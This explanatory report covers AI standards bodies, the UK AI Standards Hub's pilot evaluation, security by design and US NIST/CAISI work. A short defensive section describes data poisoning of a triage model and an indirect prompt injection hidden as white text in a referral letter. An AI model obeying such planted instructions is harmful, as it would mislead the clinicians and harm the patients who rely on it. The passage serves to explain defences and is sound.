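# AI Standards Hubs and Security-by-Design Programmes

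## Standards, standards hubs and security by design

A national AI standards hub is a publicly backed body that helps companies, regulators and civil society find, use and shape technical standards for artificial intelligence (AI). A security-by-design programme presses makers of AI systems to build in resistance to attack from the start, instead of leaving customers to patch the product later. The two overlap in documents such as EN 304 223, the European security standard for AI. According to *Shaping tomorrow*, the UK government's digital standards strategy for 2026 to 2030, that standard draws on an earlier British code of practice and turns secure-by-design principles into baseline requirements.

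### What a standard is

The word "standard" can refer to many kinds of norms, including professional and ethical ones, but its technical sense is narrower. Croatia's national standards body, HZN, formally defines a standard as a document that is based on consensus, is approved by a recognised body, and provides rules, guidelines or characteristics for common and repeated use. The AI Standards Hub's *Different types of standards* gives the simple example of A4 paper, for which the standard sets the ratio of the sides at √2 to 1. Nobody has to cut paper to that shape, but paper that has it will fit other people's printers and folders. Standards for AI are also voluntary unless a law or contract requires them.

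A standards body is an organisation that writes and publishes these documents. The AI Standards Hub's *Introducing AI standards* highlights three international bodies: the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency. Their rough European counterparts are CEN, CENELEC and ETSI, respectively. Countries also have national bodies, such as the British Standards Institution (BSI) in the UK. ISO and IEC admit one member per country, so a company that wants a say in their standards has to work through its national body. Organisations can join ITU or ETSI directly, and ETSI (2026) reported having over 900 member organisations from more than 60 countries.

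Buyers told that a product "meets an international standard" need to know what kind of standard it is, because different kinds establish very different things. A vocabulary standard only defines terms. ISO/IEC 22989 (ISO/IEC, 2022), which is available free of charge, defines AI terms and concepts so that other standards can build on them. EN 304 223, for instance, maps its phases onto the life cycle stages in ISO/IEC 22989.

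A management-system standard covers how an organisation runs its affairs. The main one for AI is ISO/IEC 42001 (ISO/IEC, 2023), which sets requirements for organisations that provide or use AI products. Organisations that follow it must assign roles, set up risk processes and keep improving them (ITU, *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, 2025). Because the standard applies to the organisation, conformity with it is fairly weak evidence about how any one model behaves.

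Product requirements apply more directly to the AI system itself. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN 304 223, 2025) uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. For example, developers shall release cryptographic hashes (digital fingerprints) of the model components they pass on, so that recipients can check that the components are authentic. Other provisions are much harder to check. One requires developers and system operators to make AI systems able to withstand adversarial attacks, but two competent testers could easily disagree about whether a given system does. Provisions like this need a test-method standard. ETSI's companion document, TS 104 216, gives guidance on how to evaluate an AI system against the provisions of EN 304 223.

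### How a standard comes about

Most standards bodies develop standards in similar stages. The AI Standards Hub's *The main stages of standards development* lists these as proposal, drafting, comment and voting, approval, publication and review. ISO and IEC set out the details in their Directives, which they have reissued as the first single set of procedures for both organisations (ISO/IEC, 2026).

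A project begins with a proposal, usually from a national body or an existing committee. The committee's participating members, the countries that have signed up to take an active part in its work, then have 12 weeks to vote. Two-thirds of those voting have to agree. At least four or five of the countries in favour, depending on the size of the committee, also have to nominate experts to do the work, so a proposal with enough votes normally still fails if too few of its supporters nominate experts.

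The experts form a working group and write a draft. They act independently and do not represent their countries, as ISO notes in its guide to voting. When they agree on a text, the committee's member countries have at least eight weeks to comment, and the committee must respond to every comment. Further drafts may follow until the chair judges that there is consensus, which the Directives define as general agreement without "sustained opposition to substantial issues by any important part of the concerned interests". Opponents have a right to a hearing and can appeal, but they have no veto.

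The draft then goes to every national body for a 12-week vote, including those that did not sit on the committee. During this period, the national bodies share the text with the public as widely as they can and base their votes on the comments they receive. In the UK, BSI runs "mirror committees" that shadow the international ones and decide the national position. This consultation is the main chance for a hospital or charity with no seat in the working group to change the wording, but by then the experts have settled most of the technical questions.

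To be approved, a draft standard needs two-thirds of the votes from participating members, and no more than a quarter of all votes can be against it. Abstentions do not count, nor do negative votes without technical comments. Suppose 30 participating countries vote and nine vote against. The draft meets the first requirement with 70% in favour. If no other country votes, it fails the second because 30% of all votes are against. If ten countries that had no part in writing the standard also vote yes, the negative share falls to 22.5% and the draft passes.

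A draft that passes and needs no technical changes goes straight to publication. Otherwise it normally comes back as a final draft for a six-week vote under the same two tests, after which nobody can change the technical content. With the default periods, the rounds of voting and comment take 38 weeks, not counting time spent drafting or resolving objections. Under the Directives, a project that has not reached the final approval stage after 36 months lapses automatically unless the committee obtains the one extension allowed, of up to 12 months.

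After publication, the committee must review a first edition within five years and decide whether to confirm, revise or withdraw it. Each confirmation can last up to 12 years, but the AI Standards Hub expects AI standards to need more frequent updates than most. For example, the vocabulary standard appeared in July 2022, and DIN's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology*, a project page of the German standards body, shows work on a second amendment starting in October 2025. The Directives allow only two amendments to a document, so a third would require a new edition.

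Committees can publish faster by using document types that require less agreement. A Technical Specification can skip the 12-week vote and go to a single eight-week ballot, again with a two-thirds majority. A Publicly Available Specification needs only a simple majority, but it expires after six years at most unless the committee converts it into a longer-lasting type of document.

### Who does what

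Five kinds of organisation work with standards, and outsiders often confuse them. A hospital might want to buy an AI triage tool, which sorts arriving patients by how urgently they need care. Under EN 304 223, the company that built the tool is the developer, and the hospital that will run it is the system operator.

The *standards body* writes the documents that the hospital might want its supplier to follow. It does not know about the hospital and will not check the tool.

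Finding the right standards takes work. *The complexity of AI standardization*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, reported more than 500 relevant standards in the UK hub's database and 420 in a Canadian one. A *standards hub* tracks and explains standards and involves people in developing them, but doesn't publish any itself. The hospital's purchasing team could use one to work out which standards apply to triage software. Its emergency doctors could use it to find out when a relevant draft is open for comment and how to respond.

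Suppose two suppliers each advertise 94% accuracy. One tested its tool on adults at a city hospital and the other on a mixed population, and they counted borderline cases differently, so the two figures are hard to compare. A *measurement institute*, such as the UK's National Physical Laboratory (NPL), works on the reference points and metrics that make results from different laboratories comparable. It does not tell the hospital how accurate a triage tool has to be.

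The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Discerning Signal From Noise* (2023) describes certification as an independent body's attestation that an organisation, product or system meets objective standards, with an accreditation body vouching for the certifier. Companies can declare their own compliance with many standards, but the AI Standards Hub gives the manufacture of medical devices as an example of a high-risk setting where self-declaration is not enough. The hospital should therefore ask who checked compliance, and against which standard.

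Only the regulator can impose requirements on all suppliers. If the law treats the triage tool as a medical device, the regulator can require evidence before the supplier sells it, and a standard may be the accepted way to provide that evidence. The hospital can write a standard into its purchase contract, but that binds only this supplier.

One organisation can have several roles, which makes them easy to confuse. BSI writes British standards, and companies use its Kitemark label to show conformity. BSI also helps run the UK's hub with the Alan Turing Institute and NPL, itself a measurement institute, according to NPL's *AI Standards Hub*.

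### Security by design, secure defaults and patches

A standard can require very little. Security by design is a view about what standards should require. It holds that makers should treat security as a requirement from the first design decision to the system's retirement, and be responsible for the result. The most widely endorsed account is a joint guide from October 2023 by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and agencies from a dozen other countries, available as the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Overview*. The guide recommends that manufacturers identify likely threats before they build and include protections in the product's blueprint. It explicitly applies to AI models as well as ordinary software.

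Security by design includes secure defaults. A product is secure by default if it resists common attacks as delivered, with the important protections switched on at no extra charge. The guide compares these protections to seatbelts, which come with every new car. Patching, by contrast, happens after the sale, when somebody finds a flaw, the manufacturer issues a fix, and the customer bears the cost of installing it.

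Limiting the triage tool to reading the patient records it needs, with no ability to change them, is a design decision. Supplying it with activity logs and two-step login already turned on is a secure default. An update released in March to fix a hole that a researcher found in February is a patch.

The case for addressing security early is that, according to the guide, a large share of vulnerabilities traces back to a fairly small set of root causes. A manufacturer that fixes flaws one by one can leave the same mistake in other parts of the code, where attackers then find it. Changing the underlying method, for instance by moving to a programming language that rules out a whole class of memory errors, removes many flaws at once. According to the guide, this costs more at the start but should lower maintenance costs later. The guide also says that secure-by-design products will still have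 vulnerabilities, so patching continues, and EN 304 223 itself requires developers to provide security updates where possible.

### What AI adds to ordinary software security

AI systems can be attacked like any other software, for example by stealing passwords or breaking into servers. Writing for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in *Introducing the guidelines for secure AI*, Claire W (2023) said that AI also has novel vulnerabilities, which developers have to consider alongside the standard ones.

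In *data poisoning*, an attacker adds malicious data to a model's training data to damage its performance or change its behaviour. For example, an attacker might plant false case records so that a triage model learns to treat a dangerous symptom as harmless. A reviewer would find no error in the code. ETSI warns that developers who train on public data will probably discover poisoning only after training, if at all, so it requires them to document where the data came from.

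*Prompt injection* is an attack on a finished model. TechRadar's *Prompt injection attacks might 'never be properly mitigated' UK NCSC warns* describes it as an attempt to manipulate a language model through hidden or malicious instructions in the content it receives. In an *indirect* injection, the attacker plants the instructions in a web page, an email or a file that the model will read later. For example, a referral letter could contain a line in white text instructing the triage tool to rank this patient first.

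Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a web form and the software runs it. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by keeping commands and user input strictly apart, but NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* argues that current language models enforce no security boundary between the instructions and the data in a prompt. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks*, the agency's technical director for platforms research explains that a model predicts the next piece of text from everything before it. He thinks a complete fix may never come, and that developers should design systems to limit the damage a successful attack can do.

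This makes the case for early security design stronger for AI than for most software, because there may never be a patch. The hospital cannot be sure that its tool will ignore the line in the referral letter, but it can buy a tool that has no authority to move a patient without a nurse's approval. In a speech that Pinsent Masons reported, Lindy Cameron, then head of the NCSC, said that the internet's infrastructure "was never designed with security at its heart" and that AI could repeat the mistake.

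### Two claims to test

Governments support this work partly on the claim that hubs lead to better and more widely used standards. The UK government wrote in its strategy that "more voices make better standards" and named the AI Standards Hub as a way to help people overcome the barriers to taking part. A hub improves a standard only if it brings in people who would otherwise have stayed away, their comments change the text, and the new text works better than the old one. Attendance figures are evidence only of the first step. Wider use is also hard to attribute to a hub, because companies may adopt a standard when a customer or a law requires it.

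The other claim is that security by design leads to fewer successful attacks. CISA's *Secure by Design* promises significantly fewer exploitable flaws by the time a product reaches the market, and the joint guide goes further, promising a lower likelihood of compromise. These outcomes are different because an attacker may need only one flaw, so a product with half as many could still be broken into just as often.

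The number of publicly recorded vulnerabilities is a poor yardstick. The joint guide cautions against treating a high count as a bad sign, because companies that look hard for flaws also report more of them. SecurityWeek has raised a more basic objection, that sellers currently award themselves the "secure by design" label based on their own private processes. Until a programme specifies which practices earn the label, nobody can compare the products that follow them with the products that do not.

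## How the UK AI Standards Hub works and what its evaluation found

The UK's AI Standards Hub started as a government-funded pilot. In January 2022, the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, took the lead, supported by BSI and NPL (Bdaily, *Government backed AI hubs launched*, 2022). The Turing contributed its research on AI and society, BSI its knowledge of how standards are developed, and NPL its expertise in measurement. The hub opened on 12 October 2022 with an event for 1,024 people, 916 of them online, according to *AI Standards Hub Evaluation 2023* (Taylor, Caeiro and Pagnacco, 2023). Taylor, Caeiro and Pagnacco work for Oxford Information Labs, a consultancy that reviewed the pilot for the hub's government sponsor, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT).

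### What keeps people out of standards work

Before the launch, the partners held six roundtables with AI companies, large buyers of AI, start-ups, regulators, civil society groups and people who already worked with standards bodies. They also surveyed more than 300 people. The AI Standards Hub reported in its launch post that most respondents had very little experience of standards work, and that every group rated the importance of standards higher than the amount of thought it had given them. The partners took this as proof of demand, although people who answer a survey about AI standards are probably more interested in the subject than most.

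One obstacle is a lack of resources, chiefly time. An ISO or IEC project can run for three years or more, and somebody has to follow it. Regulators told the partners that they had no time to influence standards and did not understand them well enough to do so. Start-ups often have too few staff even to keep track of which standards are being developed.

Another barrier to taking part is the material itself. In a DSIT interview for the review, someone from civil society said that standards bodies give newcomers no introduction, only "very boring documents", so only people with particular skills take part. These people get to know each other and the procedure, and an outsider who joins may contribute little more than a vote. Other interviewees called the field impenetrable, disorganised and too political.

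The hub does more to teach organisations how to take part in standards development than to help them cover the cost. A patients' charity, for example, can learn from the hub how to join a BSI committee, but it still has to release someone for the meetings. The hub's partners suggested adding travel money for events and a fellowship for people who take part in standards development to what the pilot offered.

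### The four lines of work

The hub's main resource is a searchable database of standards, both published ones and those that standards bodies in the UK and abroad are still writing. It opened with nearly 300 entries, had 346 by the end of the pilot, and has since passed 500. A doctor at the hospital that wants to buy a triage tool could filter the list, see what stage a draft has reached, and follow it for updates. During the pilot, the hub sent out notices of ten status changes and recommended that users comment on four open drafts. To read or comment on a draft, the doctor would click through to BSI's website. The database also doesn't include advice on which standard the hospital should adopt. In DSIT's survey and interviews, users asked for this kind of practical, sector-specific advice.

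The second line of work, community, consists of workshops, webinars and online forums. One workshop gathered views on transparent and explainable AI to inform work at ISO and IEC, and BSI tried to get newcomers to comment on drafts under review by its AI committee, ART/1. Another workshop involved certification bodies earlier than usual by inviting them to discuss ISO/IEC 42001, the management-system standard, before its publication. A separate forum for regulators grew from 21 people to 71, drawn from 25 regulatory bodies. More recently, the hub ran a consultation on EN 304 223.

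These events give users contacts and a chance to rehearse an argument before taking it to a committee, but not a vote on that committee. The partners admitted that discussions seldom led to joint work, that few civil society groups took part, and that interest was concentrated around London.

By the end of the pilot, the hub had put seven e-learning modules online and had also taught live sessions. The training covers both procedure, such as how a working group operates and how to contribute to one, and technical content, such as how to measure the uncertainty in an AI system's results. Survey respondents from private companies, the largest group among the hub's users, were most interested in the training. It does not lead to a qualification, though the partners raised the idea of a skills certificate.

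The hub's research consists of surveys of the field, analyses of where standards are missing, and policy recommendations. During the pilot, its research output was two reports and 16 blog posts. The main readers are officials and the people who decide what standards bodies work on next, and none of them has to act on the research. The partners told the reviewers that the research had produced new insights that would shape priorities in AI governance, but the reviewers had no other evidence of this.

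### How the reviewers went about it

The pilot ran from October 2022 to March 2023. DSIT provided about £1.3 million in seed funding, and the partners contributed staff time and other resources. Taylor and colleagues delivered their review in July 2023.

The reviewers drew on four kinds of evidence. DSIT surveyed the hub's users between mid-February and mid-March 2023 and got 29 responses, or 3.34% of the 869 accounts. It also held 16 structured interviews. The reviewers sent a questionnaire to DSIT and the three partners, and read the monitoring reports the partners had written for DSIT during the pilot, along with case studies and focus group notes.

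The review's analysis was independent, but its data was less so, because the department that had created and funded the hub collected the users' opinions, and the organisations running the hub supplied most of the other data. The reviewers acknowledge that they relied mainly on the partners' own reports to judge how well the partners had worked together.

The evaluation had no comparison group and no measurement from before the launch. Its survey instead asked people to recall how well they had understood standards before they came across the hub, and most said partly or not very well. The reviewers also counted any step towards the hub's goals as positive, since it couldn't be expected to reach them in six months. That is fair to a young project, but it makes it hard to conclude that the money would have done more good elsewhere.

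### What the pilot produced

Besides the 346 standards, the hub's online libraries held 98 policy documents and 71 research publications. The website had about 15,100 visitors, who ran more than 6,000 searches in the standards database. The newsletter had 1,030 subscribers. The hub held 13 events with a combined live audience of 801. That total cannot include the launch, which drew more than 801 people on its own.

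The closest measure of participation in standards work is the 793 clicks from the hub to draft standards on BSI's website. Even if each click came from a different person, only about one visitor in twenty followed a link to a draft. The click count doesn't measure how many of them read the draft or commented on it.

Taylor and colleagues do not report how many comments people submitted, how many users joined a committee, or whether any draft changed as a result. One partner wanted to measure results like these in future, for example as a percentage increase in UK participation, and the reviewers recommended setting targets for the hub's performance indicators.

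BSI could find out by asking each person who comments on its drafts whether they came through the hub. For ISO and IEC drafts, the committee must respond to every comment from a member country, so a patient researcher could trace a suggestion from a hub workshop to the final wording or to the reply that rejected it.

### What the ratings are worth

The survey asked people to rate statements from 1 to 10. The reviewers counted scores of 1 to 4 as negative, 5 as neutral and 6 to 10 as positive. They called anyone who gave a 6 or higher a "promoter", though in commercial customer surveys that word usually means someone who gave a 9 or a 10.

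Seventeen of 28 people were positive about whether the hub's resources had met their expectations, seven were neutral and four were negative. Seventeen of 25 (68%) were positive about whether the hub was helping the UK's AI community to influence and engage with standards. If two of those 17 had given a score of 5 instead, the figure would have been 60%.

A confidence interval shows how far chance alone could have moved the result. For a share *p* of *n* answers, Wilson's method, which suits small samples, puts the middle of the interval at (p + z²/2n) ÷ (1 + z²/n). The interval extends z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²) ÷ (1 + z²/n) to either side, where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.68 and n = 25, the middle is 0.656 and the interval extends 0.172 to either side, from roughly 48% to 83%. Even if the 25 had been a random sample of users, the true figure could have been anywhere in that range.

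The 25 respondents were not a random sample, which matters more. The reviewers warn that people who had lost interest in the hub were less likely to fill in the survey. If satisfied users were three times as likely to respond as everyone else, the survey would show 68% satisfied when the real share was only 41%. Nobody knows the actual ratio, and it can't be calculated from the 25 answers.

The most favourable result is that 82.4% of respondents considered the hub a good place to collaborate and share knowledge. At most 29 people responded, and 14 out of 17 is the only fraction within that limit that rounds to 82.4%, so about 12 of them seem not to have answered this question.

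The review gives two sets of answers to the same printed statement, that the hub was helping the UK to have an internationally recognised voice in standards development. In one, 67% of 24 people were positive, and in the other, 56% of 25. The questionnaire also asked about the UK's voice in market behaviour and in policy, so one of the two results probably belongs to another question. The executive summary uses the 67% figure.

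The government's public summary of October 2023 left out much of this caution. It repeated the figures "nearly 70%", 82.4% and 67% without mentioning how few people had answered, and referred to the "great impact" the hub had already had.

The interviews are better evidence that the hub was useful. People from local government, industry, civil society and academia said it had exceeded their expectations. They liked being able to filter the database and see how far along each standard was, and they said the training gave them clear information in a noisy field. Such specific praise is unlikely to be just politeness, though sixteen interviews are too few to show how common these views were.

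### From awareness to safer systems

The hub's theory of change, which sets out how its activities are supposed to lead to its goals, has four intended outcomes: the UK's AI community is well informed about standards, it can influence them effectively, other countries recognise the UK's voice, and standards support AI governance and innovation. The overall goal is trustworthy and responsible AI. The hub's work will make AI systems safer only if people learn about standards, take part in writing them and change what they require, organisations adopt the resulting standards, and adopting them makes the systems safer.

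| Link in the chain | Evidence from the pilot | Measured? |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness | Database searches, and users' own accounts of what they had learned | Partly |
| Participation | Accounts, event attendance and clicks to drafts | In the hub, yes; in standards committees, no |
| Influence | Users' opinions, and mentions of the hub in policy papers | Only as opinion |
| Adoption | Most interviewees said they could not judge | No |
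| Safer systems | None | No |

The policy papers are weaker evidence of the hub's influence than they appear. The government's AI white paper, its science and technology framework and its 2023 review of foreign and defence policy all mentioned the hub. But the government had set up the hub, so these mentions mostly show that it still supported it. Several interviewees saw a less direct link between the hub and government decisions, partly because other groups were advising ministers on AI at the same time.

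Standards take years to publish, so a six-month pilot cannot fairly be faulted for the gaps in the lower rows. But by late 2026 the hub had been running for four years, long enough for someone to check whether its users had changed any standards.

DSIT hired the consultancy Europe Economics to carry out a second study, covering April 2023 to March 2025, under an order form titled *AI Standards Hub Evaluation (Phase 2)*. The department awarded the contract on 14 August 2025, according to the government's procurement site, Contracts Finder (2025), and Stotles' *AI Standards Hub Evaluation (Phase 2)* lists its value as £49,860. The study period had ended more than four months earlier, so the consultants had to rely on records and memories. An undated DSIT survey for an independent evaluation of the hub, possibly this one, covers engagement, awareness, training and collaboration. Respondents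 who are unsure of an answer are told to give their best estimate. As of early December 2026, no findings from the second study appear to be public.

### The 23% estimate

The UK government also makes an economic case for standards in general. *Shaping tomorrow*, its digital standards strategy, appears to have come out in June 2026, judging by the date of a policy update from ANSI (2026), the American standards institute. It cites an estimate that standards account for around 23% of the growth in UK gross domestic product (GDP) since 2000. On average, that would be just under half a percentage point in a year when the economy grew by 2%.

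The 23% estimate comes from a 2022 study by the Centre for Economics and Business Research, a consultancy, which is available on BSI's website. BSI writes and sells standards, so it has an interest in the result. The strategy says standards are meant to lower production costs, help products work together, increase innovation and reduce barriers to trade, but it does not explain how the consultancy calculated the figure. Economists usually produce such estimates with a statistical model of growth over several decades. They include the number of standards in force alongside capital and labour, and attribute to standards the part of growth that rises and falls with that number.

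Growth may also produce standards, which complicates this general method. A country with expanding industries has more products to standardise and more companies that can afford to send experts to committees. Growth and the number of standards would then rise together even if standards had contributed little. It is also hard to know what companies would have done without formal standards. Some would have agreed on a common design anyway, or copied the market leader's.

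Even if the 23% figure is exactly right, it is very weak evidence of the hub's value. The study was published in the year the hub opened, so it covers a period when the hub barely existed. It counts every kind of standard in the economy, and AI standards can have been only a small fraction of these. It also estimates the value of having standards at all, whereas a hub can only make some of them slightly better or more widely used.

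The hub is too small for its effects to show up in GDP. According to the strategy, the digital sector was worth £207 billion, or 9% of the economy, in 2023, which makes the whole economy about £2.3 trillion. The pilot's £1.3 million is less than a millionth of that. The national accounts would look much the same whether the hub repaid its cost a hundred times over or wasted all the money.

Another figure in the strategy is a better argument for the hub. According to the World Bank, non-tariff measures, most of them linked to standards, now affect nearly 90% of world trade, up from 15% in the 1990s. If foreign buyers and regulators expect a British company to meet a standard, the company has good reason to want a say in it. But this supports the hub only if the hub gets such companies to take part in setting standards, and nobody has counted the comments that would help show whether it does.

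### Who runs the hub now, and who pays

Everyone involved in the pilot was worried about funding. The partners said that six months of funding, with nothing certain afterwards, had kept them from making long-term plans. They wanted DSIT to keep contributing, but DSIT wanted them to take full ownership of the hub and find other funding. Taylor and colleagues advised the partners to spend the next six months planning for the following two or three years. They suggested that DSIT should either prepare an orderly exit or become a formal partner and pay part of the cost. They also pointed out that charging users could change the hub's strategy, since it would have to serve paying users. The start-ups and charities it was set up to help would probably be the first to drop out.

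Some of the AI Standards Hub's later work came through BridgeAI, a £100 million programme to spread the use of AI in British business. The hub announced its involvement in a newsletter after the pilot. Innovate UK (2026), the public agency behind BridgeAI, says the programme's tasks include finding gaps in standards and speeding up work to fill them. It lists the Turing and BSI among the delivery partners, but not NPL. The hub's share of the £100 million is not public.

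The hub's newsletter has become less frequent. It came out every two weeks during the pilot, but the AI Standards Hub's *Newsletters* page lists only six issues between February 2025 and June 2026. This is a crude measure of the hub's activity, since staff may have been busy with something more useful, such as the hub's summits.

The second of these global summits took place in Glasgow on 16 and 17 March 2026, and it shows that the hub can still bring together key people in the field. The AI Standards Hub's published programme lists speakers from ISO, IEC, ETSI and the European committee writing standards for the EU's AI Act, and from government bodies in the United States, Canada and Singapore. The co-organisers included the OECD and the UN human rights office. In one session, participants worked through the obstacles to applying the new European security standard in critical infrastructure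 such as energy and transport. In-person attendance was by invitation, and everyone else could watch a live stream. This is common for a summit, but it helps newcomers less than the pilot's workshops did, because the people who most need contacts are the least likely to be invited.

The summit also featured a fourth organisation, the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS), which checks the competence of certifiers and test laboratories. The programme calls it a partner. The AI Standards Hub's own description is less clear, because it includes UKAS among the organisations behind the hub but defines the partnership as the Turing, BSI and NPL.

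The June strategy mentions the hub in one of its planned actions. The UK government promises to tackle barriers to participation in standards bodies and to provide support "through initiatives such as" the hub and a similar network for quantum technology. The strategy sets no budget or target for the hub. The government also promises to monitor UK participation in standards work and report publicly on its progress every year, which could prove more important for judging the hub. If those reports break participation down by technology and type of organisation, they could supply some of the evidence that the pilot review lacked.

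The greatest uncertainty is about the Turing. In July 2025, Peter Kyle, then the science and technology secretary, demanded that it concentrate on defence, security and "sovereign" AI (AI that the country controls itself). The Stack reported that the institute agreed to do more in these areas and said it would close, complete or spin out a significant number of projects that did not fit. Florian Ostmann, who had led the Turing's work on the hub, had moved to the London School of Economics by the time of the Glasgow summit.

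UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the public body that funds the institute, then issued a critical review. *Review to help shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute* praises the institute's science but concludes that its strategic alignment and value for money are "not yet satisfactory". It recommends a single mission with national resilience, security and defence at its core, and sets September 2026 as the deadline for a plan. The hub's work on security standards would fit that mission quite well, but helping consumer groups comment on a draft about transparency would be harder to justify.

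The hub no longer has an obvious leader. The Turing led the pilot and answered to DSIT for all three partners, but the government's contract notice of August 2025 describes the hub as led by the Turing, BSI and NPL together, with DSIT's support. Neither the hub's description of itself nor the June strategy names a lead partner or gives a current budget. The £1.3 million for the pilot is still the only public figure for the hub's funding. For comparison, the contract for the Centre for AI Measurement, which NPL is setting up, is worth £10.5 million before tax, according to Find Tender's *Centre for AI Measurement* (2026).

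If the Turing pulled out, the hub could probably carry on. BSI, NPL and UKAS all belong to what the government calls the National Quality Infrastructure, the permanent system for standards, measurement and accreditation, and they would have reasons to cooperate on AI even without a hub. But the Turing was the one partner from outside the standards world, and without such a partner the hub would find it harder to convince charities and start-ups that standards are relevant to them.

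## Similar bodies in other countries and at the United Nations

The US government drafts standards and tests AI models through the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement institute. The UK hub does neither. NIST's Information Technology Laboratory leads on AI standards, according to NIST's *The International AI Standards Landscape* (2026). A small centre within NIST, which has had three names since 2023, tests the most capable models.

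### How NIST drafts texts for standards bodies

Private organisations lead the writing of standards in the United States. NIST coordinates the federal government's role, working with other agencies and industry to identify important projects and the gaps between them. NIST cannot require companies to adopt a standard.

NIST's nearest equivalent to the UK hub's work is a pilot project on "zero drafts", early versions of standards that it writes before any committee has started. Jesse Dunietz, who leads NIST's group on AI standards and guidelines, writes in *AI Standards Zero Drafts* that people kept telling NIST that they needed some AI standards as soon as possible, and that the work needed expertise from a much wider range of people. The two requests are hard to meet together, because a committee with more kinds of members usually takes longer to agree.

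NIST therefore tries to consult widely first. As NIST describes the process, it asks the public which topics to take up, publishes a concept paper on each one it selects, and then drafts a text and revises it over several rounds of comment. It then submits the text as a proposal for a new project to a standards body, which can change or reject it.

Contributing to a NIST zero draft is much easier than joining a standards committee. A patients' charity can send an email or offer to host a listening session without committing a staff member to three years of meetings. NIST also publishes all submissions, so a researcher could compare them with the next draft and see whose suggestions were adopted. The weakness is that NIST decides what to keep, so a zero draft is a NIST proposal however many people contribute. A country that brings a finished text to an international committee also starts with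 an advantage over those that bring only comments.

One of the pilot's two drafts covers the documentation that developers publish about models and datasets, and lists fields that it should or could contain. With a common list, the hospital choosing between two triage tools could look up the same facts about each. The other draft is a general framework for testing and evaluation and will leave out specific test methods. It would help an organisation plan its tests, but two laboratories could follow it and still get results that are hard to compare.

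It is not yet clear whether zero drafts speed anything up. NIST published the project's web page in March 2025 and released the first full draft, on documentation, in July 2026, with comments due by 16 September. If that draft goes to ISO and IEC, it will still have to go through up to 38 weeks of votes and comment periods. A zero draft can reduce only the time a committee would have spent drafting and arguing, and the 16 months NIST took must be subtracted from any saving.

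NIST has also published a report outlining a possible way to evaluate whether an AI standard meets its goals, such as promoting innovation, minimising harm and earning public trust. The UK hub's reviewers lacked such a method, though NIST's outline is not yet evidence that any standard has worked.

### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISSI

The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and placed it within NIST. According to NIST, the institute's main activities were working with its UK counterpart to test models before release, drafting guidance for developers on reducing risks, and helping to start an international network of similar institutes.

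In June 2025, Howard Lutnick, President Trump's commerce secretary, turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It stayed within NIST and became industry's main government contact for testing, according to NIST (2025). In 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general, so the new name does not mean that the centre now works on a different technology.

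According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre leads unclassified evaluations of AI capabilities that could threaten national security, such as hacking or making biological and chemical weapons. It compares American systems with those of adversaries, writes security guidelines and helps industry develop voluntary standards. It also has to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad and help ensure US "dominance" of international standards. The UK hub tries to be a neutral convener, but a body with those last two duties is not one, and foreign committees have reason to keep that in mind when they read its proposals.

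Some of CAISI's work resembles a hub's. In February 2026, it launched an initiative on standards for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves) and asked the public for information on agent security. NIST (2026) also announced listening sessions on what keeps particular industries from adopting AI.

CAISI depends on voluntary agreements for access to unreleased models. CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reported new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which cover testing before and after release and joint research. Earlier partners had renegotiated their agreements to fit Lutnick's directives.

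CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) illustrates what such a centre can tell the public that a standards hub cannot. GLM-5.2 is a Chinese open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. CAISI found that it was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released in June 2026. It was about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, and about as good at hacking as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released in February 2026.

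The comparison uses a scale on which 400 points mean ten times the odds of solving a task (NIST, 2026). A lead of *d* points therefore multiplies the odds by 10^(*d*/400). A 200-point lead multiplies them by about 3.2, which would raise an even chance of solving a task to about 76%. The ranking matters less to a buyer than the summary's warning that people who run open-weight models on their own machines can get around any safeguards the models have.

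### A small budget and no permanent director

The Associated Press, in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), put the centre's allocation at $10 million a year. That is only about an eighth of the budget of its UK counterpart, the AI Security Institute, which is separate from the UK hub. OpenAI, whose models the centre would be testing, has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

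The centre has also struggled to keep a director. In April 2026, the administration hired one, whom MeriTalk identifies as Collin Burns, and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. A Commerce official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that Fall's appointment had always been temporary and that the department expected to name a new director in the coming weeks. In November, the post was still vacant, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, was filling in.

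The Associated Press also reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research. According to Gizmodo's summary of a *Wall Street Journal* report, administration officials had told CAISI in June to pause public reports on its model reviews while they implemented a new executive order. Officials were increasingly worried that people could use advanced models for cyberattacks or to develop biological weapons.

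The order required the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA to set up a classified process for measuring AI models' hacking ability. According to a letter from Senator Ted Budd's office (2026), the NSA's director would decide when to share the results with developers and researchers. Budd supported the order's security aims but asked the White House to let CAISI keep publishing where possible. He argued that open findings help other researchers, and that CAISI's reports on security flaws in DeepSeek's models had helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese products.

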